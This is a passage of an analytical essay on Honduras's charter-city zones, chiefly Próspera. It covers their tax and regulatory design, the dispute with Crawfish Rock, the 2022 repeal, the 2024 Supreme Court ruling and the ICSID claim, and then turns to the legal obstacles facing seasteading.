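Próspera's taxes are low and simple. It takes 1 percent of a business's revenue, 5 percent of wages and 2.5 percent of sales. It keeps 88 percent of what it collects, and the other 12 percent goes into a trust for development in Honduras.

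A tax on revenue has an odd effect, because it ignores costs. Take a firm whose profit is a fraction *m* of its revenue. A 1 percent tax on revenue takes this share of its profit:

share of profit paid in tax = 0.01 / *m*

In Próspera, a software firm that keeps 40 percent of its revenue as profit pays 2.5 percent of that profit in tax, while a grocer who keeps 2 percent pays half. The ordinary Honduran tax on company profits is 25 percent, so the two systems cost the same at a profit margin of 4 percent. Próspera's tax is much lower for biotechnology, finance and software, but can be higher than the mainland's for a shop on thin margins. This probably influenced who came.

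Most commercial disputes in Próspera go to arbitration, in which the two sides agree to accept the decision of a private judge or panel instead of a court's. Próspera has its own arbitration centre, but firms can choose a different forum in their contracts. Arbitration is common in international trade, where neither side trusts the other's courts, and it works well between two companies with lawyers. It is less reassuring for a resident with a claim against the company that runs the city. Romer's worry about the independence of judges in private cities applies here too, though the arbitrators may be fair.

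### How a firm chooses its rules

Próspera's most unusual feature is that businesses such as clinics, banks and builders can choose their own regulations. A firm can adopt the rules of a foreign country from an approved list, write its own and ask the zone to approve them, or operate under common law, where there is no detailed code and people who are harmed can sue for compensation. Firms in industries with serious risks also have to carry liability insurance.

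A clinic that wants to sell an experimental injection for $25,000 might first consider adopting a rich country's regulatory code. Patients and insurers would recognise the code, and the clinic could use standard forms and training. But if that country bans the sale of drugs that its regulator has not approved, adopting its code would put the clinic out of business. A foreign code could be ideal for a dentist or an architect, but it is useless to someone who came to Roatán to avoid such rules.

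So the owner writes a code. It might require a doctor to examine each patient, a written explanation of what is still unknown about the drug, blood tests after one, six and twelve months, and a public report of every serious side effect. The zone can accept the code, reject it or ask for changes. A good code could be better than existing law because it would be written for this treatment. But someone has to judge it, and while a large national regulator employs thousands of specialists, a small city has to borrow or hire the few it can afford. The city also earns money when the clinic opens, which gives it a reason to approve the code.

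Under the common-law option, the owner needs no such approval. If the injection hurts a patient, the patient can claim that the clinic was negligent, and an arbitrator decides what a careful doctor would have done. The threat of paying damages is supposed to make the clinic careful.

Insurance is there to make that threat real, since a small clinic could simply go bankrupt. Say the insurer believes that one patient in a thousand will suffer serious harm and that each case will cost $2 million. The expected cost is then

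0.001 × $2,000,000 = $2,000 per patient

and the premium has to be somewhat higher. If the clinic stops screening out people with weak hearts and the risk rises to one in two hundred, the expected cost rises to $10,000. The insurer would want to know about that, and might send an inspector. Supporters see this as regulation by someone who loses money when things go wrong, which is more than most civil servants do.

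The idea works best for common accidents that show up quickly. Insurers can price the risk of bad wiring because they have seen thousands of badly wired buildings. They have no such record for a new gene therapy, so they might refuse cover or guess at the price. If the therapy causes cancer fifteen years later, the patient would have to prove what caused it, and the clinic and its policy may both be gone. Advance approval by a public regulator is slow and sometimes far too cautious, but it at least requires evidence before patients take the drug.

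The clinic's taxes would be modest. With 200 patients a year, it would owe $50,000 on revenue of $5 million and another $50,000 on wages of $1 million. If the sales tax applied to treatments, it would add $125,000, bringing the total to $225,000. The development trust would receive $27,000 of that total.

### What exists on Roatán

Construction of the city's first purpose-built buildings, designed by the German architect Patrik Schumacher, began in 2021. Próspera now has an office building for its administration, a fourteen-storey apartment tower and a workshop where robots cut timber into building parts. It has sold property and hosted conferences on cryptocurrency and longevity. In April 2022 it recognised Bitcoin as legal tender.

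Próspera's size is hard to establish. A commonly cited population figure for 2024 is 2,000, but that probably includes many e-residents, who register online to do business through Próspera and live elsewhere. The number of people who live there seems to be much smaller. Counts of registered companies can also overstate its size, since a company can incorporate in Próspera without having an office there. Job totals can mislead too, because construction employs many people only until the building is finished.

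Próspera has continued to attract investment. Biotechnology events in 2024 led to $1.5 million in venture investment, which would not pay for a single clinical trial of most drugs. In January 2025, Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, announced that its investment arm would back the project. Its support suggests that serious investors still saw some value in Próspera after Honduras repealed the ZEDE law in 2022 and its Supreme Court ruled against the zones in 2024. However, a venture investor needs only a small chance of a very large return.

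Próspera's medical businesses have drawn the most attention. The start-up Minicircle offered a gene therapy there that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved. The therapy makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein linked to muscle growth. In 2023 Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for spending heavily to try to slow his own ageing, flew in for a $25,000 injection. The neuroscientist and physician Christin Glorioso said that such treatments had no evidence behind them and "likely will kill someone by inducing cancer or liver failure".

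Glorioso's forecast may be too gloomy, but Johnson's visit is almost no evidence about safety either way, because he is a single patient who feels well and takes many other treatments. The best argument for Próspera is that informed adults should be free to take such risks, and that someone has to be the first to try a new therapy. That argument would be much stronger if the clinics had to publish the results for everyone they treated. Medical tourists also go home afterwards, so if something goes wrong, doctors and insurers in another country will probably deal with it.

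Minicircle, one of Próspera's best-known businesses, later fell out with the city and is fighting it in an American court, even though Próspera offers its own system of justice. The case is one of several concerning Próspera that have been going on in the United States since December 2025, with claims ranging from fraud to defamation. Courts have yet to rule on the main allegations.

As an exit option, Próspera is open to people with money and a foreign passport, and it gives them different rules. A biotechnology founder, for example, can do things there that would be illegal at home. But the city relies on Roatán's airport, electricity supply and rubbish dump, so the island's authorities could make life there very difficult without changing its legal code.

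### Morazán and Orquídea

Ciudad Morazán used the same law as Próspera, but for much more ordinary people. It lies near Choloma, an industrial city in northern Honduras with many *maquilas*, factories that assemble goods for export. Its developer planned a gated neighbourhood of cheap housing for factory workers, and later factories inside the gates. Crime was a serious problem in the region, and the plan was to give residents safe streets and a short walk to work.

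Morazán is closer than Próspera to what Romer had in mind, since a Honduran factory worker can reach it by bus. Its guards and street lights matter more than its rules. A tenant who dislikes Morazán can leave at the end of the lease, while someone who bought an apartment in Próspera has to find a buyer first. But a worker whose landlord, local government and perhaps employer all depend on one developer could lose a great deal by quarrelling with it.

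Orquídea, the third zone, is an agricultural business near San Marcos de Colón in southern Honduras, and is barely a political community. It planned large greenhouses to grow produce for export. For private disputes, it adopted the common law of Delaware, the American state where many large companies are registered. Its main attraction was presumably that it offered an exporter stable rules, and an ordinary special economic zone might have done that nearly as well.

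Próspera got nearly all the publicity, so Hondurans mostly argued about ZEDEs as if they were all like Próspera. Morazán's tenants had little to do with gene therapy or Bitcoin, but their legal status depended on the same amendment as Próspera's.

### Crawfish Rock

Próspera's land on Roatán borders Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of mostly Black, English-speaking islanders. When that land changed from ordinary private property to part of a ZEDE, the villagers became neighbors of a jurisdiction with its own laws. They had never voted on it, because the exception for thinly populated areas made a vote unnecessary.

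The state may still have owed them a consultation. Honduras ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169 in 1995, according to *Biodiversity Research in Central America*, a comparison of the region's countries. The convention gives indigenous and tribal peoples a right to consultation on projects that affect them. Honduras recognises the English-speaking Black islanders as a distinct people, so the villagers had a reasonable case that the convention covered them. But even a proper consultation might not have changed anything, because the convention does not give communities a general veto, and the same study describes a proposed Honduran law that would leave the final decision with the government.

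The villagers' greatest fear was losing their homes. A drawing on the project's website included parts of Crawfish Rock in Próspera's later stages, and the ZEDE law allowed the Honduran state to expropriate land, with compensation, to expand a zone. Many island families have lived on the same land for generations without perfect paperwork, and they had good reason to doubt they would do well in a legal fight with a company backed by American billionaires.

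Próspera replied that it would never take anyone's land by force. Its charter forbids expropriation, and Brimen has called for Honduras to ban it everywhere. This answer deserves to be taken seriously. It fits his politics, since libertarians tend to regard expropriation as theft, and seizing land would hurt a company that sells secure property rights.

It did not fully address the villagers' fear, because the power to expropriate belonged to the Honduran state, which Próspera's charter could not bind. The villagers had no contract with the company, so they had to trust that it would refuse land if a friendly government offered it, and that any later owner would do the same. Próspera's investors had insisted on much better protection for themselves.

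Villagers in Crawfish Rock have also argued with Próspera over groundwater and sewage, and the road through the village stayed unpaved while a tower went up next door. The development trust was supposed to spread some of the benefits, but little of its money seems to have reached the village. Próspera's tax rates are low and few businesses pay them, so the trust may not have had much to spend. Some villagers may have gained from construction work, and a large hotel on the same site could have caused many of the same problems. But a hotel would have remained under the authority of the municipal government, which the villagers help elect.

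The dispute became a national symbol. The UN human rights office in Honduras criticised the zones as a threat to sovereignty and citizens' constitutional rights, and opponents in other towns asked which village would be next. Xiomara Castro, the wife of ousted president Zelaya, made repeal of the ZEDE law a central promise of her presidential campaign. She won in November 2021, when most of Próspera was still a building site.

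## What protects a zone when the host state changes its mind?

Castro took office in January 2022. In April, the Honduran Congress voted to abolish the zones, thirteen months after Honduras made an agreement promising Próspera's developer stable rules.

A state strong enough to give a city its own laws can also take them back, and potential investors know it. Economists call this a commitment problem. A more solemn promise doesn't help much if the same state makes and enforces it, so founders of zones look for ways to make breaking the promise slow or expensive. Próspera had a constitutional amendment, a favourable Supreme Court ruling, a stability contract and two treaties, so its experience is a good test of all these protections.

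### When is a promise worth keeping?

Suppose a zone brings its host a benefit of *T* every year. Ending the zone's autonomy would bring a single gain of *G*, which could be land, tax revenue or votes. The host would also expect a penalty of *A*, such as compensation, lost investment or trouble with the investors' home government. The host cares less about next year than about this one, so it multiplies next year's benefit by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the following year's by *d*², and so on. The future benefits it would give up are then worth

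*Td* + *Td*² + *Td*³ + … = *T*·*d*/(1 − *d*)

and the host keeps its promise while

*T*·*d*/(1 − *d*) + *A* ≥ *G*

In an invented example, *T* is 20, *A* is 150 and *G* is 250, all in millions of dollars. If *d* is 0.9, the future benefits are worth 180 and the left side comes to 330, so the host keeps its promise. If *d* is 0.5, the future benefits are worth only 20 and the left side comes to 170, so the host breaks it. The host switches from one to the other at a *d* of about 0.83. Because *d* measures how much the people in power care about later years, an election or a coup can change it overnight, even if the zone, the contract and the penalty stay the same.

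A zone's survival depends on what politicians care about, which may differ from what is good for the country. Castro had promised in her campaign to abolish the zones, so she would have lost support by keeping them, and few Hondurans would have missed Próspera. A young zone is especially easy to abolish because its jobs and taxes are mostly still to come. An older zone has more defenders, but it also has more worth seizing.

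A penalty also deters less if it arrives late, when somebody else may be president. Próspera's developer began its case against Honduras in December 2022 and is still waiting for a decision four years later. A penalty of 150 that arrives after four years counts for about 98 today if *d* is 0.9, and about 9 if *d* is 0.5.

The gain from revoking can also come from abroad. An AI power that disliked a zone might offer the host cheaper access to its models in return for closing it. If the offer raised *G* to 400, even the more patient government in the example would close the zone.

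### Madagascar in 2009

Madagascar's plan for charter cities ended before there was a contract. It depended on President Ravalomanana, who was already in trouble over a different land deal. Daewoo Logistics, a South Korean company, had negotiated a 99-year lease on about 1.3 million hectares to produce maize and palm oil. Andry Rajoelina, the mayor of the capital, led protests against the president. The lease was one of several grievances, and it was easy to explain to a crowd.

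Ravalomanana gave up power in March 2009. Rajoelina took over with the army's support and cancelled the Daewoo deal. After that, no politician in Madagascar had much to gain from offering foreigners another large piece of land, however different Romer's idea was. A guarantor country couldn't have helped, because there was no charter yet to guarantee.

### The repeal of 2022

Honduras had made its zones much harder to abolish. Amending the Honduran constitution requires a two-thirds vote of Congress in two consecutive regular sessions. Repealing the ZEDE law also required a two-thirds vote, plus a referendum in any zone with enough residents.

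Late on 20 April 2022, Honduras's Congress voted by a show of hands to remove the zones from the constitution. About an hour later it voted to repeal the ZEDE law. The secretary of Congress declared both votes unanimous. If that was right, deputies from the party that had created the zones also voted to end them.

The repeal of the law took effect within a week. The constitutional change still needed a second vote, but Castro's allies no longer had enough support to pass it, and Congress let the 2023 session end without voting. The two-session rule therefore worked as intended, at least for a while, and Honduras was left with a constitution that allowed the zones but no law to govern them.

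The ZEDE law provided that, if Congress repealed it, it would stay in force for existing residents and investors for at least ten years, or longer if their contracts specified it. Congress ignored this clause, and the preambles to both decrees ruled out compensation.

Officials then contradicted each other about what the repeal meant. Within days, the tax authority published a note concluding that the three existing zones could continue for at least fifty years. The speaker of Congress called the zones' investors criminals. In June, the head of customs expected the zones to become ordinary free zones. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's main written argument in its case against Honduras, also describes a private meeting that November. By the company's account, the economy minister would not state the zones' legal status and called the government's public statements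 a "political position".

The government may have been vague on purpose. The company argues that if Honduras takes the position that the company's rights no longer exist, then Honduras has expropriated its investment. By never quite taking that position, the government could denounce the zones without giving the company one of its best arguments. But the government may also have been disorganised. Congress had begun the year with two rival speakers, and nobody seems to have planned what would happen to the people and firms already in the zones.

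Próspera stayed open, but it came under pressure that was slower and harder to prove than a shutdown. According to Honduras Próspera Inc., a Honduran bank froze a subsidiary's accounts in June 2022, and the bank's executives privately blamed the banking regulator. The company also says the tax authority stopped processing tax numbers for firms registered in the zone, which made it harder for them to use local banks. This is only the company's account, but it fits Romer's worry that officials can obstruct a zone while its charter is still in force. Meanwhile, the committee that oversaw the zones kept approving rules and registering new land for Próspera despite Congress's vote.

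### The ruling of September 2024

The Honduran Congress had tried to abolish the legal framework for the zones but failed to finish. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional, including the constitutional amendments of 2013. The court could strike down those amendments because a few articles of the constitution, including those on territory and the form of government, cannot be amended.

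The ruling applied *ex tunc* (from the beginning), so it treats the ZEDE law as if it had never been valid. An ordinary repeal ends a law from that day on, and rights that people acquired earlier may survive. A ruling *ex tunc* is far more dangerous to an investor, because the ten-year transition was itself a clause of the ZEDE law and is void too if the whole law was void from the start. The same reasoning could void any contract that officials signed under powers the law gave them.

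The judges acknowledged that the effect they gave the ruling had no precedent in Honduras. Honduras Próspera Inc. complains that the judges' short passage on existing investors makes no sense, because they claim to protect those investors' rights while denying them. The ruling also left property owners with a practical problem, because property that joined Próspera had left the national land register and Honduras made no arrangements for putting it back. Someone who bought a flat there may now find it hard to prove to a bank or a buyer that they own it.

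The company says that Castro packed the court, and it has some evidence. The board that vetted candidates in 2023 excluded judges who had upheld the zones. The new chief justice was the aunt of the president's son-in-law, and opposition politicians accused her of timing the session so that substitute judges could replace absent ones. The case before the court concerned a single article on education. But Castro's party got only six of the fifteen seats, and the two older parties shared the other nine.

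Supporters of the zones had also benefited from political control of the court, since the judges who approved the zones in 2014 owed their majority to the 2012 dismissals. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, calls those dismissals a coup by technical and institutional means. Each side has a fair complaint about the other's judges, and an investor could not safely have relied on either court for fifty years.

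### Stability clauses and the Kuwait treaty

In a stability clause, a state promises not to change the rules for an investment for a fixed period. Such clauses are common in mining and oil, where a company has to spend a great deal before it earns anything. Próspera's developer relies on three of them.

The ten-year minimum in the ZEDE law was the weakest protection, because it depended on the law it was supposed to outlast. The company also had its own stability agreement with Honduras, dated 9 March 2021, which the parties amended on 18 November, ten days before the election that Castro won.

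Hondurans could reasonably object to agreements like this if an official picked by an investor could bind their country for decades. The law expected a zone's technical secretary to be able to sign them, and Próspera's developer nominated the secretary for its own zone. In 2022 it nominated a lawyer who had briefly worked for it as assistant general counsel. The oversight committee had to approve the choice, and there may have been nothing improper about it.

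The third promise is in a treaty with Kuwait that Honduras signed in 2014 and that came into force in 2016. It guarantees the ZEDE rules to Kuwaiti investors for at least fifty years. Próspera's developer is American, so it relies on a trade agreement in which Honduras promised to treat American investors no worse than those of any other country, a common provision called a most-favoured-nation clause. The company concludes that Americans must therefore get fifty years too.

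The tribunal has yet to decide whether this ingenious argument works. The Honduran tax authority accepted a version of it in a note of April 2022, though it relied on a similar clause in the ZEDE law. The great advantage of a treaty is that a Honduran court cannot cancel it. Under international law, a state can't use its own constitution to excuse a breach of a treaty. The 2024 ruling could void the clause in the law, and perhaps the contract, but it left the treaties in force.

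### The claim against Honduras

The company and two affiliates filed their case in December 2022 with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. They filed under CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Its investment chapter lets American investors bring claims against a member state without asking the US government to do it for them. Three arbitrators hear the case.

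The company mainly argues that Honduras failed to give it fair and equitable treatment, which the agreement requires. Arbitrators have often read that phrase as protecting an investor's legitimate expectations. Honduras advertised the zones abroad, approved Próspera and promised in writing that the rules would last. The company says it spent its money because of those promises. It also relies on the Kuwait treaty and claims that Honduras broke both the stability agreement and Próspera's charter. If Honduras denies that the company's rights still exist, the company alleges that this is expropriation.

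The claim became famous because the company originally sought about $10.7 billion, which Impakter's *Honduras Withdraws from ICSID Amid Investment Dispute* puts at roughly a third of Honduras's annual output. In its memorial of October 2025, the company instead asked Honduras to restore its rights or, failing that, to pay $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for threats and damage to reputation. News reports still often use the original figure, as El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) did in a June 2026 headline.

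The memorial gives a figure close to the old one as what the company's business plan would have been worth if everything had gone ahead. The company's experts took four forecasts of how Próspera would grow by 2049 and calculated what each would be worth today.

| Forecast | Land (acres) | Residents in 2049 | Value today (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 978 | 80,047 | 1.4 |
| Expected | 4,058 | 332,111 | 4.7 |
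| Optimistic | 10,058 | 823,145 | 9.9 |
| Full upside | 30,058 | 1,646,939 | 26.4 |

The unweighted average of the four values is $10.6 billion, more than twice the value of the forecast the company called "expected". Well over half of the total comes from the last row, in which Próspera has about as many people as Shenzhen had in 1990.

The $1.63 billion comes from a more careful method. The experts estimated what three parts of the project would have been worth if they had succeeded, and multiplied each value by its chance of success. The first city on Roatán, with 60,000 residents, and an industrial port at La Ceiba would together have been worth about $1.4 billion, with a 69.8 percent chance. A later expansion on Roatán would have been worth $1.3 billion, but only if the first city had worked, so its chance was 0.698 × 0.698, or 48.7 percent:

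0.698 × 1.4 + 0.487 × 1.3 ≈ 1.61

Adding what the land and buildings would be worth if the projects failed brings the total to $1.69 billion. The experts then subtracted about $64 million, mostly for the property the company still has, leaving $1.63 billion.

Some of the assumptions are hard to accept. The 69.8 percent is roughly the share of American property and management companies that survive for five years, excluding those that closed voluntarily. A firm can survive that long without building a city of 60,000 people, and most attempts to found a new city fall far short of that population. The experts drew their benchmarks from successes such as Singapore, Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Dubai's financial centre.

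The experts also halved the usual allowance for the risk of doing business in Honduras, arguing that the zone's autonomy protected it from the country's troubles. Arbitrators do have to calculate damages as if the state had kept its word, but a buyer in 2021 would still have paid less for Próspera because the next government might be hostile.

The company says it has invested about $166 million. If the tribunal rules against Honduras but doubts the forecasts, it could award an amount closer to that.

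### Honduras's objections

Honduras has so far tried to stop the case on procedural grounds. In February 2024 it gave notice that it was leaving the ICSID convention, and its membership ended that August. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela had left before it. According to Impakter, a government spokesperson complained that ICSID should never have registered Próspera's claim. The attorney general argued that the system prevented Honduras from fighting corruption. Leaving did not end the case, because under the convention a state's withdrawal does not cancel consent it gave earlier.

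Honduras also argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* traces this argument to Honduran legislation of 1988, and notes that the company never challenged the repeal in a local court. The tribunal rejected the objection on 26 February 2025, finding that the trade agreement did not require investors to exhaust local remedies (ICSID, *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR*). If the objection had succeeded, the company would have had to take its complaint to a judiciary whose highest court had just declared the zones void.

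In January 2026 Honduras asked the tribunal to decide some objections to its jurisdiction before hearing the merits. A state that wins at that stage avoids years of argument about what it did and what it owes. The company opposed the request, and the tribunal refused it on 19 March in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) because the objections overlapped too much with the merits.

None of these decisions settled whether Honduras broke a promise or owes anything. Honduras could still win on jurisdiction, as it did in a different case. *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional* (Sarmiento, 2026) reported in October that a tribunal had found it had no power to hear a $460 million claim by JLL Capital, a Mexican company.

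### The position in December 2026

Castro's party lost the presidency in the November 2025 election, and Nasry Asfura of the National Party, which had created the zones, took office in January. Asfura signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) gives 16 August as the date of the country's return. The government hopes membership will attract foreign investment.

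In the model, rejoining raises the penalty for breaking future promises. But Honduras left and came back in just under two years, and a later government could leave again on six months' notice. Another withdrawal wouldn't affect investors who already have a case, but anyone considering investing in 2027 can't be sure which rules will apply if they end up in a dispute.

Asfura has not restored the zones' legal status. In September, Cruz (2026) described them as still legally void in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. The same month, Ortega (2026) reported in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* that Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council wanted talks to settle the zones' situation in line with the Supreme Court's ruling. In October, Tercera Información warned of a renewed push for the zones and described popular movements organising against it.

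The arbitration is still undecided. The country's highest court has ruled that Próspera never legally existed, but the town continues to operate and was still expanding on Roatán in June, according to El Mostrador.

### Protecting a promise or punishing voters?

Brimen says Honduran officials approached him in 2016 and spent months persuading him to invest. Honduras had already promised stable rules in a law and a treaty, and in 2021 it signed a contract as well. The company's supporters argue that if Honduras can break all three without penalty, investors will never again believe such promises from poor countries, which especially need to make them because investors trust them least. Arbitration does part of what Romer wanted a guarantor country to do.

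Opponents of investor arbitration see it as a penalty on a democratic decision. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), from a sustainable development think tank, reports that Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the return to ICSID, arguing that the system puts foreign capital above collective rights and control of territory. The zones are an unusually good example for them because Hondurans never voted on the zones in a national referendum, and a fifty-year promise covers more than twelve presidential terms. When voters did get a chance, they elected a candidate who had promised repeal, and they may now have to pay for the repeal, which Congress passed without a recorded vote against.

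The company disputes that the public wanted repeal. It cites a poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their choice. Other issues mattered more to them, as is true of most policies in most elections, but that doesn't show they liked the zones. A survey of 1,000 people in late 2023 is better evidence for the company. In it, 60 percent agreed that the government should use every legal instrument, including the zones, to create opportunities. The question probably made it easy to say yes, but the result suggests that opposition was less universal than the vote in Congress implied.

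Investors also knew they were taking a political risk. The Supreme Court had struck down the first version of the zones in 2012, after opponents filed more than fifty constitutional challenges. Investors in such a place expect high returns partly because a future government might turn against it. If taxpayers then cover the loss in full, investors receive a reward for a risk that taxpayers carried. This objection is even stronger for money invested after the repeal. The company says it raised $148.8 million in its second funding round even after Honduras turned against it.

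Much of this disagreement is about the amount. Democracies routinely compensate people when they take land for a road, and few people think this makes the road undemocratic. Repaying what the company spent in good faith, minus what its property is still worth, would treat it similarly. But the company is claiming almost ten times what it invested, or about 5 percent of Honduras's yearly output. If changing a policy costs that much, a poor country's voters might be unable to afford it, even if they are free in theory to do it.

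Honduras was already facing at least ten other investor claims, several over energy contracts, when the company filed its memorial. The threat of another claim is less effective against a government that already has a bad reputation among investors, because it has less to lose. A large state with little need for outside capital might ignore the threat, as China ignored Britain's complaints about Hong Kong.

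### Money instead of self-government

Próspera's developer says it would rather have its zone than compensation, and its first request to the tribunal is to restore its rights. This is unlikely to work, because the trade agreement allows a tribunal to order the return of property only if the state can pay compensation instead. It is also doubtful that the power to write a city's civil law counts as property.

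An award of money is also easier to enforce than an order to restore a zone's powers. Courts in ICSID's member states have to treat the financial part of an award like a final judgment of their own, so a company with an unpaid award can pursue a state's commercial assets abroad. But no foreign court can make Honduran police accept Próspera's rules or a Honduran registrar recognise its land titles.

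Any money would go to the companies that brought the case. A nurse at a clinic in Próspera and a factory worker who rents a house in Morazán are not parties to it. The treaty protects investments but not a community's right to govern itself. If Honduras paid the full amount and closed the zones, Próspera's investors would do very well, while people who had moved there for its rules would lose them.

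The claim may protect the zone more while it is undecided. Honduras has a reason not to clear the zone by force, since that would strengthen the company's case that it was expropriated. The company can also offer to drop its demand in exchange for a secure legal status, and said in its memorial that it hoped for a deal with new leaders after the 2025 election. Asfura's government might want to avoid having to pay the claim. But the Supreme Court's ruling limits what it can offer, unless Congress amends the constitution a third time and the judges let the amendment stand. Without such an amendment, Próspera could probably still become an ordinary free zone, with tax breaks but subject to Honduran courts.

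## Can people found a new polity at sea?

Every zone described so far stands on land that a state controls, and Honduras showed how quickly a state can turn against one. Seasteaders want to build where no state owns the ground. People have tried this since the 1960s, with ships, steel platforms and heaps of dredged sand. Nobody has created a self-governing settlement at sea that other states accept, though one family has held an old fort in the North Sea for almost sixty years.

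### Government as an industry

Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, treat government as an industry in which states are the firms and residents are the customers. They estimate that it takes in about 30 percent of world output, or $18 trillion a year, yet new firms almost never enter. Friedman said in a talk that entering the industry takes a war, an election or a revolution (summarised in the Adam Smith Institute's *Patri Friedman*).

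Friedman and Taylor think competition would make governments better, but that political reform can't create it. Only governments can pass the reforms that would let competitors in, and they have little reason to weaken their own monopoly. Charter cities have the same flaw in their view, because an existing government has to agree to them. Friedman and Taylor would rather change the technology. Railways made remote parts of the American West worth settling for people other than the Native Americans who already lived there, and cheap floating structures might make the ocean worth settling too.

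Leaving would also be cheaper at sea, because water carries heavy objects at low cost and a family that disliked its government could tow its house to a place with a different one. This answers the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that bad government on land lowers the price of the houses under it, so an owner takes the loss whether they stay or sell. A floating house holds its value better because the owner can move it.

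A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Let *M* be the cost of moving the house, *S* the money value of everything else the family would lose by going, such as jobs and friends, and *r* the yearly interest rate. A permanent extra tax of *t* a year costs the family *t*/*r* in today's money, so leaving is worthwhile only if

*t*/*r* > *M* + *S*

and the government can take up to *r*(*M* + *S*) a year before the family goes. Say that towing the house costs $30,000 and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the family has no other ties, the government can take only $1,500 a year. If its ties are worth $200,000, the government can take $11,500, and even free towing would bring this down only to $10,000.

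Friedman and Taylor accept most of this. They write that jobs and social ties limit people's mobility far more than the cost of moving does, so movable houses would have only a minor effect on competition between governments. They expect more from businesses, because businesses can move more easily. If governments compete for the customers most likely to leave, everyone else should benefit from the better service. But this works only if a government has to treat everyone alike. Many states already give tax breaks to companies that threaten to leave and charge everyone else the full rate, and a floating government could do the same.

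Lee (2010) argues in *The Problem with Seasteading* that a government's power comes from people's wish to stay near each other, and that people in a floating city would be no more willing to move than people in Brooklyn. Their government might even have more power than New York's mayor, because unhappy New Yorkers can move to New Jersey.

This is convincing for a city, but less so for a small group that can move together. Friedman and Taylor's best example is the Bajau Laut, sea nomads of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on boats until the 1950s. They moored in communities of five to fifty families, and closely related families could leave together to join another community or start one. They gave a coastal lord preferential trade in return for the protection they needed from slave raiders. If he treated them badly, they could usually turn to another lord further up the coast. Their freedom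 depended on having several protectors to choose from, and a floating community in a world with two or three AI powers might not have that choice.

Friedman and Taylor (2020), in *Entry Barriers and Competitive Governance*, later shifted the emphasis from free movement to the difficulty of starting new governments. This part of the case is easier to defend, because even if hardly anyone ever towed a house away, an open frontier would let people try forms of government that no existing state would allow, provided that states left the frontier alone.

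### Who governs the sea?

The main treaty on the subject is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). The United States has never ratified it but treats most of it as binding custom. Under the convention, a state's authority weakens with distance from its coast, measured in nautical miles (about 1.85 kilometres each).

| Zone | Distance from the coast | Who has authority over a seastead |
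|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | The coastal state, almost as on land |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 nautical miles | The coastal state if the seastead is an artificial island or a similar structure; mostly the flag state if it is a ship |
| High seas | Beyond that | The flag state, meaning the country where the seastead is registered |

Foreign ships may pass through a state's territorial sea, but the people aboard have no right to stop and found a town there. A seastead in these waters needs the coastal state's permission, and its legal position is much like Próspera's.

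Many seasteading plans go wrong because of the law on exclusive economic zones. Foreign ships can sail through these zones freely, but Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the coastal state the exclusive right to build or authorise artificial islands there. It also gives that state jurisdiction over customs, taxes, health, safety and immigration on the islands, which are most of the things seasteaders want to decide for themselves.

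The article leaves a small gap. Apart from artificial islands, it covers only structures that have an economic purpose or might interfere with the coastal state's rights. The owner of a private floating home could argue that neither condition applies. In practice, the owner would have to persuade the coastal state, which might already have sent its navy.

The high seas look more promising because Article 87 of the United Nations convention includes the freedom to build artificial islands there. That freedom belongs to states, though, so private builders need a state to exercise it through. Article 89 also bars every state from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas. A private group has no recognised sovereignty to claim, and if it became a state, the ban would apply to it. If it claimed only the platform and not the water, a foreign warship could still lawfully sail right up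 to the platform, because an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own.

On the high seas, only the flag state normally has jurisdiction over a ship. Articles 91 to 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea let each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but require a genuine link between the state and the ship. The flag state must have the ship surveyed, make sure its officers are qualified and oversee working conditions on board.

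A ship's flag can let people escape one country's law by putting them under another's. Women on Waves, a Dutch group, takes a ship to countries that ban abortion and provides abortions just outside their territorial waters, where Dutch law applies on board. A seastead could also change flags if its flag state turned hostile, as long as another country would register it, whereas Próspera can't move to a different host.

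A seastead without a flag has the least protection. A warship normally may not board a foreign ship on the high seas, but Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes an exception for ships without nationality. The article only lets the warship check the vessel's status, but American courts have held that any state may apply its own law to a stateless ship. If a navy mistreated the residents, their home countries could object, but no flag state would have the right to object on the seastead's behalf.

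A seastead therefore ends up under a coastal state, under a flag state or unprotected. Even outside territorial waters, a government may intervene. Casino ships once anchored just outside American waters, and the authorities shut some of them down by exceeding their own territorial limits. Governments can also act against the people on land who keep a seastead running. After the Second World War, the United States made it a crime to take people to a gambling ship. In the 1960s, Britain banned British businesses from advertising on unlicensed radio stations that broadcast to the country from ships and old forts. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea later gave several states the right to prosecute such broadcasters, including any state where people could receive the signal.

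Friedman and Taylor credit the radio stations with pressuring European governments, which eventually liberalised broadcasting. Seasteads might likewise change policy on land even if they don't survive.

### Three platforms that states removed

Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, built a platform of about 400 square metres in the Adriatic, just outside Italy's territorial waters. In 1968 he declared it the Republic of Rose Island, with Esperanto as its official language. Italian police occupied it within two months, and the navy blew it up the following February. Italy later extended its territorial waters from 6 to 12 nautical miles, and they now include the platform's site.

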